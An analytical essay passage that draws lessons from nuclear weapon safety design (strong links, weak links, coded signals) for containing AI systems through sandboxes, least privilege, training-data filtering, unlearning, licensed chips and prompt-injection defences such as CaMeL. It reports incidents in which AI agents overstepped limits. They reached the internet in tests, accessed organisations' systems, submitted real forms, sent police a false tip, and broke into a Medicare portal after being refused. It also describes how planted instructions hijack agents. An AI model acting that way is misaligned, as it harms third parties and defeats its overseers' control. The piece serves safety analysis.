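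Walske wrote that the standards would not make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. This was optimistic, because nobody could show that a weapon met them. The United States counted 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. By the 3/n rule, that record shows only that the probability of detonation is below about 9 percent per accident. Even this is generous, because in many of the early accidents the capsule was not in the bomb. It would take 3 million accidents without a detonation to support Walske's limit of one in a million per accident, and 3 billion weapon lifetimes to support the limit of one in a billion per lifetime under normal conditions.

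Tests could not show that a weapon would be safe in accidents nobody foresaw. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, estimates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 percent confidence that one safety subsystem fails less than once in a thousand times under one set of conditions. Most such tests destroy the hardware. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, says that no number of tests would be enough, because nobody knows which accidents to reproduce.

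### The burned circuit boards

Engineers had also tried to calculate the probability with fault trees and elaborate computer models. According to Plummer and Greenwood, the models assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. They wrote that engineers were expecting "charred insulation or melted solder" to act as a safety device. Some of these assumptions had no technical basis, and a short circuit could cause further damage with unpredictable effects.

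Stevens took charge of Sandia's new nuclear safety department in 1968. He distrusted the tiny probabilities that military contractors calculated, and he agreed with a colleague at Livermore in California that neither of them would attach probabilities to safety analyses. Instead, the department studied how weapon parts behaved in fires and crashes. Circuit boards melted and made new connections. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact or a stray current could force a switch closed. Weaver writes that the results shocked even the safety engineers, who filled a "burned board room" with damaged parts to show to managers and visiting officials.

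Nobody could predict where the current would go in these boards. That made them harder to deal with than a part that always failed dangerously, which designers could have replaced or worked around.

Stevens recalls that his first guideline for a new approach was not to depend on probabilistic arguments. He wanted engineers to put the safety hardware on a table, state how each part would behave, and invite sceptics to challenge them. His department's approach became known as Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, and it rests on isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

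### Barriers, strong links and weak links

Designers first isolate the parts needed for a nuclear detonation by enclosing them in a barrier that keeps out electricity and any other energy that could set them off. A perfect barrier would make the weapon safe but useless, so the barrier needs a gate. This gate, called the strong link, is a rugged mechanical switch that keeps energy out until it receives the right signal. It has to stay locked through crashes, electrical faults and at least the early part of a fire.

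Incompatibility means that only a deliberate order can produce the signal that operates a strong link. Twenty-eight volts was a poor choice because much of the aircraft's wiring carried that voltage. A strong link instead needs a long coded pattern of pulses, and engineers choose one with odds of an accidental match far below one in a million. The weapon does not store the pattern, so a fault inside the weapon cannot release it. Most strong links also lock permanently after one wrong pattern, so stray pulses have only one chance to match.

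No barrier can survive everything, and a fuel fire will eventually weaken even a strong link. The principle of inoperability is that the weapon should already be unable to work by then. Designers choose a part that the weapon needs, called the weak link, and make it from a material that melts well before the barrier or the strong links fail. Wolfgang compares the strong link and the weak link to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire, and calls the contest between them the "thermal race".

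His examples show how the parts work together:

| Situation | Strong links | Weak link | Why there is no detonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary storage | Locked | Intact | Nobody has sent the signal |
| A power line falls on the weapon | Locked | Intact | The strong links keep the current out |
| A power line falls on it during a long fire | May have failed | Melted | An essential part no longer works |

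The danger is that the strong link fails while the weak link still works. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that the two were not always close together in the first generation of devices, so a local hot spot could defeat the strong link and leave the weak link intact. Ideally, designers place them side by side so that they heat up together.

A weapon typically has two strong links of different types. Designers claim that each of the two safety subsystems protecting it in an accident has a one-in-a-thousand probability of failure. They treat the two as independent and multiply the probabilities to get one in a million.

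### The argument for positive control

The case for this design can be set out in four steps:

1. Nobody can list every accident that a weapon might suffer.
2. In any accident, a nuclear detonation requires suitable energy to reach certain parts while those parts still work.
3. Engineers can make a few simple parts respond predictably to any accident, so that the energy stays out until the weapon can no longer work.
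4. The weapon's safety therefore does not have to depend on a list of accidents.

The South Dakota fuse accident makes the first step hard to dispute. The claim about energy is basic physics, but designers still have to find every route the energy could take. For example, fire or impact might set off the weapon's conventional explosive directly, and a coded switch would not prevent that. A separate rule requires that if the explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be less than one in a million.

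The argument depends mostly on the claim that a few parts will respond predictably, which can be called the predictability premise. Donnell defines "predictable" as certain to happen on the basis of knowledge and experience, and requires that knowledge to rest on properties that engineers can identify, analyse, test, control and verify. A weak link meets this definition well. Engineers can identify the material that has to melt, calculate how fast it will heat up, and test samples in a furnace. The factory can control the composition and check each batch. The material melts at the same temperature whether the heat comes from jet fuel or rocket propellant, so engineers do not need to know what will be burning.

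The premise still requires some foresight. In effect, designers replace an endless list of accidents with a short list of physical stresses, such as heat, crushing, shock and stray electricity. But an accident can combine these stresses. For example, a crash might tear a weapon open so that fire reaches the strong link first. Donnell advises assuming that the stresses could occur together or in the worst possible order, but someone still has to work out what that order is.

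Sandia's engineers also differ in how much they claim. Weaver writes that a properly built design can assure the Walske figures in any accident. Brewer writes more carefully that engineers "assert" that a weapon meets them, based on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. Brewer's version is more accurate. The argument gives good reason to think that an accidental detonation is very unlikely, but one in a million is not a measured figure like a pump's failure rate.

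Using positive control on a learned system also requires assuming that the system, or at least the barriers around it, will behave predictably.

### A weapon that always works and never goes off

Engineers face the always/never dilemma because any part that can stop a weapon from detonating by accident can also stop it from detonating on command. Suppose a weapon works 99 percent of the time, and designers add two strong links that each operate correctly on command 999 times in 1,000. The weapon would then work about 98.8 percent of the time. A general might resent losing even 0.2 percentage points of reliability to prevent an accident that had never happened.

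The weak link largely avoids this conflict because nobody expects a weapon to work after a fire. Designers can let an accident ruin the weapon, as long as the weak link survives ordinary service. Strong links are harder to design because they have to open on command. Sandia Lab News (2013), marking the 1,000th strong link built for one type of missile warhead, describes their purpose as improving safety without compromising reliability.

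Readiness is even harder to reconcile with safety. A 1987 Sandia history of weapon safety, published by the National Security Archive, concluded that nobody could claim "in an absolute sense" to be taking every action to make weapons safe as long as the military kept them fully assembled and on alert. Storing the nuclear capsules separately would have been safer, but the weapons would have taken too long to prepare for use.

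Military officers often resisted new safeguards. In the late 1950s the Army opposed putting motion-sensing switches in missile warheads, arguing that an extra switch would make the warheads less reliable. Sandia's staff called the devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers objected that they had no "goof off" personnel.

The dispute became more serious in 1974, when Sandia's vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon should be modified or retired. Stevens recalled that the response in Washington was "mostly delaying actions". When the engineers showed their burned boards, some defence officials were furious because they saw this as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

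A formal review in the mid-1970s found that engineers could not determine how unsafe the existing weapons were. Senior officials decided that, since no weapon had detonated accidentally, they could keep studying the problem and improve the weapons gradually. This reasoning was poor because the accident record could not rule out a chance of detonation of several percent per accident. Borrie (2014) adds in *A Limit to Safety* that the Air Force wanted to spend its budget on new weapons instead of repairing old ones.

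Delays continued into the next decade. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials evaded questions about the warhead on a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. In 1990, after Congress and the *Washington Post* raised the issue, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned the missile from alert bombers in peacetime.

### What the accident record can support

No American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, but Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety cannot be the main reason. In 1990, more than 20 years after engineers first recommended it, only half of the stockpile had it. In 1998, some of the oldest weapons still had no strong links that needed a coded signal. The accidents at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule all happened before the design existed. The end of routine airborne alert probably greatly reduced the number of accidents, so the modern design has had few severe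 tests outside the laboratory.

Nuclear weapons accidents have done harm even though none has caused a nuclear detonation. At Palomares, the conventional explosives in two bombs went off, and the United States had to remove about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Strong links and weak links are meant to prevent a nuclear explosion, but they do not stop an impact from setting off the conventional explosive.

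Specialists now seem fairly comfortable with the safety of the warheads themselves. Weaver cites a 2012 workshop held by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists, where participants were generally more worried about cost, command and control, and cyber attacks. One said that warhead safety "is not something I lose sleep over".

### Luck and organisational failure

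The political scientist Scott Sagan gave a much less reassuring account in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which draws on Perrow's theory of inevitable accidents. He found that the American system for controlling nuclear weapons had all the features that, according to the theory, lead to accidents. Safety competed with other goals, faulty reporting and denial got in the way of learning, and backups made the system more complicated and encouraged people to take risks. He concluded that anyone who predicts nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever should have to prove it, and should not rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

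Borrie, writing for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), applies Sagan's argument to nuclear-armed states in general. Most of them publish little about their accidents, so outsiders cannot check their claims. Borrie also warns against relying on past success, using the example of a turkey that grows more confident with every meal until the day before Thanksgiving.

Much of Sagan and Borrie's evidence concerns false alarms. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip led American operators to believe that Soviet missiles were coming. Strong links do not protect against a war that starts this way, because the crews would be carrying out a genuine order and would send the correct signal. Sagan and Borrie are right about this danger, but the three principles were meant to prevent accidental detonations.

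Their objection applies more directly to the people who have to pay for, install and maintain the safeguards. The history supports Sagan on this point, because the main obstacle after 1974 was that the people in charge of the weapons were slow to act on what the engineers told them.

Malcolm Jones's *Chasing the Black Swan* (2023) is the fullest reply from a weapon engineer. Jones works at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs Britain's warheads, and argues that its designers already follow Perrow's advice to keep systems simple and their parts separate. They use a few strong safeguards, because each extra one makes it harder to be sure that the safeguards do not affect one another. They rank human procedures lowest, because people who check each other's work are seldom truly independent. Jones's example is from 2007, when the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed missiles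 from one base to another. According to the National Security Archive, the missiles then sat unguarded for hours.

This reply is convincing about the hardware. For organisations, the engineers' main answer is independent review. Sandia's safety assessors have separate managers and funding from the designers, and can challenge any aspect of a weapon's safety. But reviewers can only report a problem, as Sandia's engineers did in 1974, and half the stockpile still lacked the modern design 16 years later.

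### How much searching is enough

Jones also asks when engineers can stop looking for hazards they do not know about. No search can prove that there are none left. Britain has had no major nuclear weapon accident, but Jones acknowledges that the number of weapon lifetimes so far comes "nowhere near" to proving that its warheads meet their safety standards. Stevens similarly wrote of the American stockpile that the public should realise the risks can never be zero or fully known.

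The British system has four layers. Designers make the case that a warhead is safe, a separate group challenges it, and senior decision-makers weigh both sides and add their own judgement. In the fourth layer, scientists with no fixed agenda keep investigating the warhead's materials and technology, asking "what if", even after everyone else has approved the design. Jones admits that this can look like an unproductive expense, but knows of no better way to find a hazard when nobody can say where to look.

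Jones answers "how much is enough" by saying that the effort should match the worst possible consequence. He wants compelling evidence that an accidental nuclear explosion is less likely than a natural catastrophe of similar size, and he holds that the search should never end. This standard is reasonable for a government that owns a few hundred warheads of a few types and keeps them for decades. But it has no stopping rule, so it is little help to anyone who has to set a budget or a release date.

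Jones separates hazards that nobody could have known to look for from those that people could have found but wrongly dismissed. The burned circuit boards are the second kind. Any engineer in 1958 could have put a board in a fire and measured where the current went, but the safety calculations already assumed the solder would melt harmlessly.

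## Isolating a learned system and removing what it can do

Nobody could predict where current would flow in a burned circuit board, so weapon designers surrounded unpredictable parts with predictable ones. Developers can try the same with a neural network. Isolation then means closing the routes from the system's output to the outside world, and inoperability means the system lacks the ability to do a particular kind of harm.

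### Sandboxes, permissions and a protected core

A neural network only does arithmetic, so an agent built on one needs an ordinary program to turn the network's output into actions such as deleting a file. Developers can put a barrier in that program or in the system it runs on. The usual barrier is a sandbox, a closed computing environment where the agent can run programs and change files without affecting anything outside. When the agent tries to open a file or contact another machine, the operating system checks the request against a list of what is allowed and refuses anything else. A stronger sandbox puts the agent in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, so that a flaw in the agent's operating system does not expose the real computer. If the sandbox has no network connection, the agent cannot send an email or change a website.

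Most useful agents need some access, but developers can keep it small. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this principle least privilege: every program should have only the access its job requires. An agent that answers delivery questions has to read order records and draft replies. If its account cannot issue refunds, a customer who persuades it to promise one still won't get the money.

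These limits are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force in 1972, recommended a protected core that checks every access, that other programs cannot alter, and that is small enough for people to analyse completely. The rest of the system can then be large and poorly understood. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, an operating system core of this kind with about 10,000 lines of code, meets its specification. But many sandboxes rely on the core of Linux, which has tens of millions of lines, and nobody has checked all of it.

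The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, shows what can happen without a separate core. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. An earlier model had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam when the settings were wrong, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. Leveson and Clark Turner later reported that the older machine's software had a similar fault, but its effects there were mostly limited to blown fuses.

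John Rushby's *Kernels for Safety?* (1989) points out that a protected core can stop the rest of the software from doing certain things, but cannot make that software do its job. A core can therefore keep an agent from erasing a company's accounts, but it cannot make a medical chatbot give the right dose.

### Barriers outside the model and restraints inside it

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and to stop when they reach a limit. Such restraint is much harder to specify than a barrier. An engineer can specify that a machine may contact only two addresses, and a tester can check whether it can reach any others. With trained restraint, the tester can only estimate how often it fails, and the next round of training may change that rate.

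Many developers add a classifier, a separate program that reads what an agent is about to do and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Because the classifier is separate, training the agent does not directly change it. But most classifiers are learned systems too, and their errors are about as hard to list as the agent's.

### Barriers that were missing, broken or left open

Several incidents in 2026 tested these barriers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, which the first review had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found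 nothing else as serious.

All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so there was no barrier for Claude to break. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed.

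The false statement also seems to have weakened the models' restraint. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models saw evidence of a real connection and may have explained it away. The company now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if the barrier fails.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, so in that case a working barrier did fail. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute is now building controls to restrict when agents can go online.

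The models in these security tests ran without some of the safeguards on public versions, so the incidents do not show how often a customer's agent would misbehave. But they show that people leave barriers open by mistake and also open them on purpose. Weapon designers had a similar problem because a strong link must open for a proper order, but it stays closed nearly all the time.

### Real websites and an Australian health portal

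In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious behaviour from a wider range of tests and from staff use of Claude. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or credentials, and got around limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

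Three of the cases, which Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes, show how differently a limit can fail:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times, expecting another confirmation page.
- A research model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it, and the model submitted the real one.
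- Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms.

The practice form was the opposite of fail-safe design, because when the safe copy was lost, the model could still reach the dangerous original. A test with no route to the real site would have stopped. The police tip is another example of the listing problem, since the instructions listed some forbidden actions but left out the one that mattered. The police department's filters marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic did not discover the tip for two months.

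Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, it moved some tests offline and abandoned others. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in the company's tests. This is weak evidence that they will stop future cases, because the company already knew what the tools had to catch. The cutoff is a stronger measure because it does not depend on recognising a bad action.

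The incident in Australia was more serious. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal, lacked the usual public safeguards, and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal held aggregated figures and no individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But the portal had refused the agent's requests, and Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote the Australian prime minister as saying that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer".

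OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message the next day. The government had not detected the breach itself. It now plans to make AI companies report such incidents and to set up a regulator, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

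The agent needed the web to do its research, so the last barrier between it and the data was the portal's own security. OpenAI had not designed that security and could not have tested the defences of every site the agent might visit, whereas a bomb's designers choose the steel in its barrier and can test a sample by crushing it. Once an agent is on the open internet, its developers depend partly on barriers that other people built for other purposes.

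Barriers around agents also have to withstand repeated attempts to get around them, a problem that weapon designers could mostly ignore. A fire does not try another route when one is closed, but an agent may try dozens. Anthropic now has its own models attack its sandboxes so that engineers can repair the weak points, which is probably the nearest equivalent of a furnace test. Jet fuel burns no hotter than it did in 1968, but each new model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, so engineers have to repeat the test with every model.

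### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Isolation fails if someone opens the barrier, but a system that lacks a dangerous ability would still not pose that particular danger. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of this idea so far in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about hazardous biology from the training data and trained language models on the rest.

The filter first searched each document for terms on a list that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 relevant documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the main training data, were kept without further review. In the stricter version of the experiment, the researchers discarded all the others. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of training and kept about half. Filtering used less than 1 percent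 of the computing needed for training.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers tested them with biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The questions first needed some cleaning up, because a model could have scored 46 percent by always picking the longest answer, while guessing gives 25 percent. On the hardest form of the test, where a model judges each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

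The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred.

This is strong evidence that leaving knowledge out of training works better than suppressing it later, but the attack used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Someone with more of the missing documents and a larger budget could presumably teach the models what they lacked. The models were also far smaller than leading commercial ones, and models of that size may be able to infer some of the missing facts from the rest of biology.

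A filtered model can also use knowledge supplied to it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. An agent with a search engine could find such passages by itself. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic, made the models worse at using the passages, but none of the defenses the researchers tried withstood retraining and a supplied passage together.

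Filtering training data works better for removing facts than for removing skills. A developer can leave out papers about dangerous viruses and still have a model that writes good English. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal relied on knowledge of how websites work, and a model without that knowledge would program poorly.

### Whether unlearned knowledge comes back

Most developers would prefer to remove knowledge from a model they already have. Unlearning methods do this with further training, for example by penalising the model for correct answers on a topic. It is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped expressing it.

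In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, then retrained the model on some of them. Learning the date of one battle does not reveal the date of another, so if the model also recovered the facts left out of the retraining, it must have kept them all along. With the methods they tested, the model regained 88 percent of its original accuracy on those facts.

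Harmless retraining can have a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained their protected models on Wikipedia articles, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this kind of recovery to sentence patterns in the new text, so avoiding the forbidden topic would not be enough to prevent it. The paper also cites several studies in which unlearned models produced supposedly forgotten information when someone reworded the question, so current unlearning hides information more than it removes it.

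A weak link is different because its melting is irreversible, as *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) requires. A model's parameters are numbers in a file, so anyone who has the file can copy it, retrain the copy, and start again from the original if the attempt goes wrong. A strong link locks after one wrong signal, but an intruder with a million copies of a model can try a million times to restore what was removed. One success is enough because the restored model can be copied too.

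Data filtering is more like the early practice of storing a bomb's nuclear capsule separately. The dangerous part is absent from the start, and the main risk is that someone inserts it. This comparison suggests that filtering will work best when a company keeps its model's parameters secret, because outsiders cannot retrain the model and the company controls which documents reach it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could supply sensitive material only to trusted users. If anyone can download the model, filtering still makes misuse harder, but nobody can stop users from adding the missing knowledge.

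### Chips that stop without a licence

Parameters are easy to copy, but the chips that run large models are expensive physical objects, so some researchers have proposed chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. In a design called offline licensing, each licence is a short file, digitally signed by a regulator, that permits one named chip to do a fixed amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, adds the allowance to a counter in protected memory, and counts down as it works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops until another licence arrives, so an interruption in licensing leads to the safe state, as a loss of pressure does in a train's air brake.

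Much of the technology exists. James Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing*, argued that makers could add a basic version by updating the chip's built-in software, perhaps within a year. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already had the necessary security features. Petrie acknowledged that an owner with the right equipment could tamper with the hardware, though doing this to thousands of chips might be difficult. The published work consists mainly of designs, which have not been tested against owners who have millions of dollars' worth of idle chips and a strong reason to defeat the controls.

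The most prominent critic is Nvidia, whose chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that building a kill switch into a chip creates a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile states to exploit. Offline licensing partly answers this objection, because the chip does not obey remote commands and the mechanism need not be secret. But a thief who stole the regulator's signing key could license any chip, and an attack that stopped the regulator from issuing licences would eventually shut down every user's chips, including those hospitals rely on. Buyers may also distrust the seller's government. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in one of its chips, and the company denied there were any.

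Withholding licences is also a slow way to stop chips. If each licence lasts about 30 days and the regulator stops renewing them, the average chip keeps running for another 15 days. An agent that breaks into a portal in an hour would have finished long before most licences expired. A shorter term would reduce the delay, but a brief fault at the regulator would then do more damage, which is the always/never dilemma again.

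The larger problem is that the counter measures how much a chip calculates, not what the calculation is for. A licence might stop a smuggler from training a large model on stolen chips, but it would not have stopped the OpenAI agent, which presumably ran on chips whose owner would have held a licence.

### What an owner has to give up

All of these measures take something useful away. Agents are valuable because they can search the web, run programs and use a company's records, and isolation cuts those connections. If a model were so isolated that nobody could read its output, it would be safe but useless. Removing a model's knowledge of how viruses spread also removes knowledge that helps people make vaccines.

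What an owner loses by isolating a system or removing what it can do depends on the system's job. The middle column of the table lists what an owner could remove while the system still does its work.

| Job | What the owner can remove | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting X-rays | The network, all tools, and every output except "refer" and "do not refer" | A patient sorted wrongly |
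| Repairing a company's software | The internet, and access to the live system | Bad code that the company later adopts |
| Answering medical questions | All tools | Bad advice |
| Researching on the live web | Passwords, payments and private files | Whatever a website lets a visitor do, or fails to prevent |

Isolation takes nothing useful from an X-ray sorter, which works without a network. A software agent loses only a little, since it can work on a copy of the code with manuals stored alongside. The objection therefore fails for these jobs, and an owner who leaves the connections open is taking a risk for almost no benefit.

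The web researcher is at the other extreme, since no setting removes all of the danger without also removing some of the usefulness. Its owner might try to make the connection read-only, but an agent has to send a site a request to read a page, and some sites take actions in response to requests. The owner could instead supply a stored copy of the web, which would work for questions about history but not about this morning's prices.

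Owners should arguably use narrow systems for most work, since most of it is narrow, but they may not do so. The military gave up separate capsules for the sake of readiness, and companies that sell general agents are under similar pressure from customers who ask for more connections. Anthropic could cut off the internet in its own tests because the restriction affected only its own work. A company that did the same to its customers' agents would lose many customers to a competitor.

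Even a well-sealed system has to pass something to the outside to be useful. The code the software agent writes does no harm in the sandbox, but the company wants to run it on the live system, where the sandbox no longer limits what it does. Someone therefore has to decide when the code may leave the sandbox.

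## Requiring a deliberate, unmistakable order

A company that lets an agent run code outside its sandbox faces the same problem as the designers of the strong link, a lock in a weapon that must open for a genuine order and nothing else. The designers made the order too distinctive for an accident to imitate, a principle called incompatibility. This works only if the lock responds to orders predictably, and a language model does not. Engineers have therefore tried to build the lock outside the model or to put a person in charge of the lock.

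### A path through a maze

Weapon engineers call the order that opens a strong link the unique signal. Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare it to a path through a maze. Each junction offers two ways to turn, only one sequence of turns leads to the exit, and a wrong turn leads to a dead end with no way back. Each turn represents an "event" in the signal, of type A or type B, such as a short or long electrical pulse. A correct event moves the strong link forward one step, and a wrong one locks it in the safe position.

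If an accident produced As and Bs like tosses of a coin, the chance of its producing a particular pattern of n events would be:

(1/2) × (1/2) × ... × (1/2) = 2⁻ⁿ

The usual pattern has 24 events, so the chance of matching it at random is about 1 in 16.8 million. Ten events would already bring the chance down to about one in a thousand, the highest chance of failure that designers allow for each of a weapon's two safety subsystems. They added the other 14 so that the signal would contribute almost nothing to the subsystem's total chance of failure, and in case a pattern had weaknesses nobody had noticed.

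The calculation assumes an accident produces only one pattern. Some strong links can be reset, because certain delivery systems need a way to reverse the order. Designers of these switches assumed an electrical fault might last for 30 days before anyone corrected it. If the fault produced one complete pattern every second (an invented rate), it would produce about 2.6 million patterns and have a one in seven chance of matching a 24-event pattern. One resettable switch used 47 events instead, which would reduce the chance to about 1 in 54 million.

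### Why the choice of pattern matters

Accidents seldom produce the two types of event equally often, because the layout of a cable or a circuit board can make one much more common than the other. Nobody can work out this bias in advance for every possible accident.

Consider a pattern of 23 As followed by one B. Coin tosses would be no more likely to produce it than any other pattern of 24 events. But if a damaged circuit produces an A 23 times out of 24, the chance becomes:

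(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 1/64

The bias has made a match about 260,000 times more likely. A pattern with 12 As and 12 Bs doesn't have this weakness. If p is the chance of an A, the chance of producing the pattern is p¹² × (1 − p)¹², which is highest when p is one half. Any bias makes a match less likely, so the designers don't have to predict the bias.

A pattern with equal numbers of A and B can still be easy to produce by accident. A loose live wire might swing back and forth between two contacts and produce A, B, A, B, which would almost certainly match an alternating pattern. Spray and Cooper therefore also balance the pairs, so that A is followed by A about as often as by B, and likewise for B. By their formula, any process in which each event depends only on the one before has at most about a 1 in 8 million chance of producing their example of a well-balanced pattern. They warn that the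 chance in an actual accident could be higher. Other rules, based on experience with real equipment, exclude long runs, symmetry and regular repetition.

The pattern is usually not secret. The weapon itself contains a copy of sorts, because steel teeth inside the strong link match the pattern as a lock matches its key. But designers must not store the pattern in the wiring and computers that carry the signal, where a fault could release all of it at once. The crew's equipment sends one event at a time, and everything between it and the strong link handles each event in the same way. Engineers can check a design by asking which parts they would have to change if the pattern changed. Any such part between the crew's equipment and the strong link contains some information about the pattern.

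With this arrangement, engineers have to understand how the devices at the two ends behave in a fire, but they don't have to analyse the long, complicated channel between them.

### How a web page can imitate an order

Language models share the weakness of the early 28-volt switches, because a false order can reach them in the same form as a real one. An agent receives its owner's instructions, a web page and a stranger's email as one stream of words, and predicts the next word from all of it. If the web page contains text that resembles an instruction, the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

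In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant has hidden a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it. Databases once had a similar problem, because website visitors could type commands into a form meant for names. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C argues that prompt injection may never be solved as completely, because a language model does not distinguish internally between commands and data.

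Telephone engineers faced the same problem earlier, when callers could control the network by whistling the right tones. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how a standard adopted in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer affected the network.

An owner might give the agent a password and tell it to obey only instructions that include the password. This would copy the unique signal but not the strong link, a mechanical switch that engineers can test. The switch's steel teeth either match an event in the signal or lock the switch. The part of the agent that checks the password is still a learned system, and an attacker who can get the agent to skip the check does not need to guess the password.

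The 2⁻ⁿ calculation also does not apply when someone chooses the events, and the writer of a malicious web page can keep rewording a false order until it works.

Training has made recent models harder to fool. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested each of five models on 949 combinations of tasks and planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 36 percent of the time against GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, and never against the newer GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the test, and cite a large public competition in which people successfully attacked every leading model entered.

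### CaMeL

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich took the telephone engineers' approach. Their system, CaMeL, does not try to make the model recognise false orders. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

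1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, finds Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never sees the contents.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
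4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule about recipients. If the address is not one the user already trusts, it asks the user to approve it.

A planted instruction in the email can no longer add a step, such as forwarding the user's other messages, because the program was finished before the email was opened. It can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the division between two models in 2023, and his design had this gap, which CaMeL's labels are meant to close. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar example, in which the planted text cannot change the subject or body of the message, and the recipient's address keeps its untrusted label wherever the program uses it.

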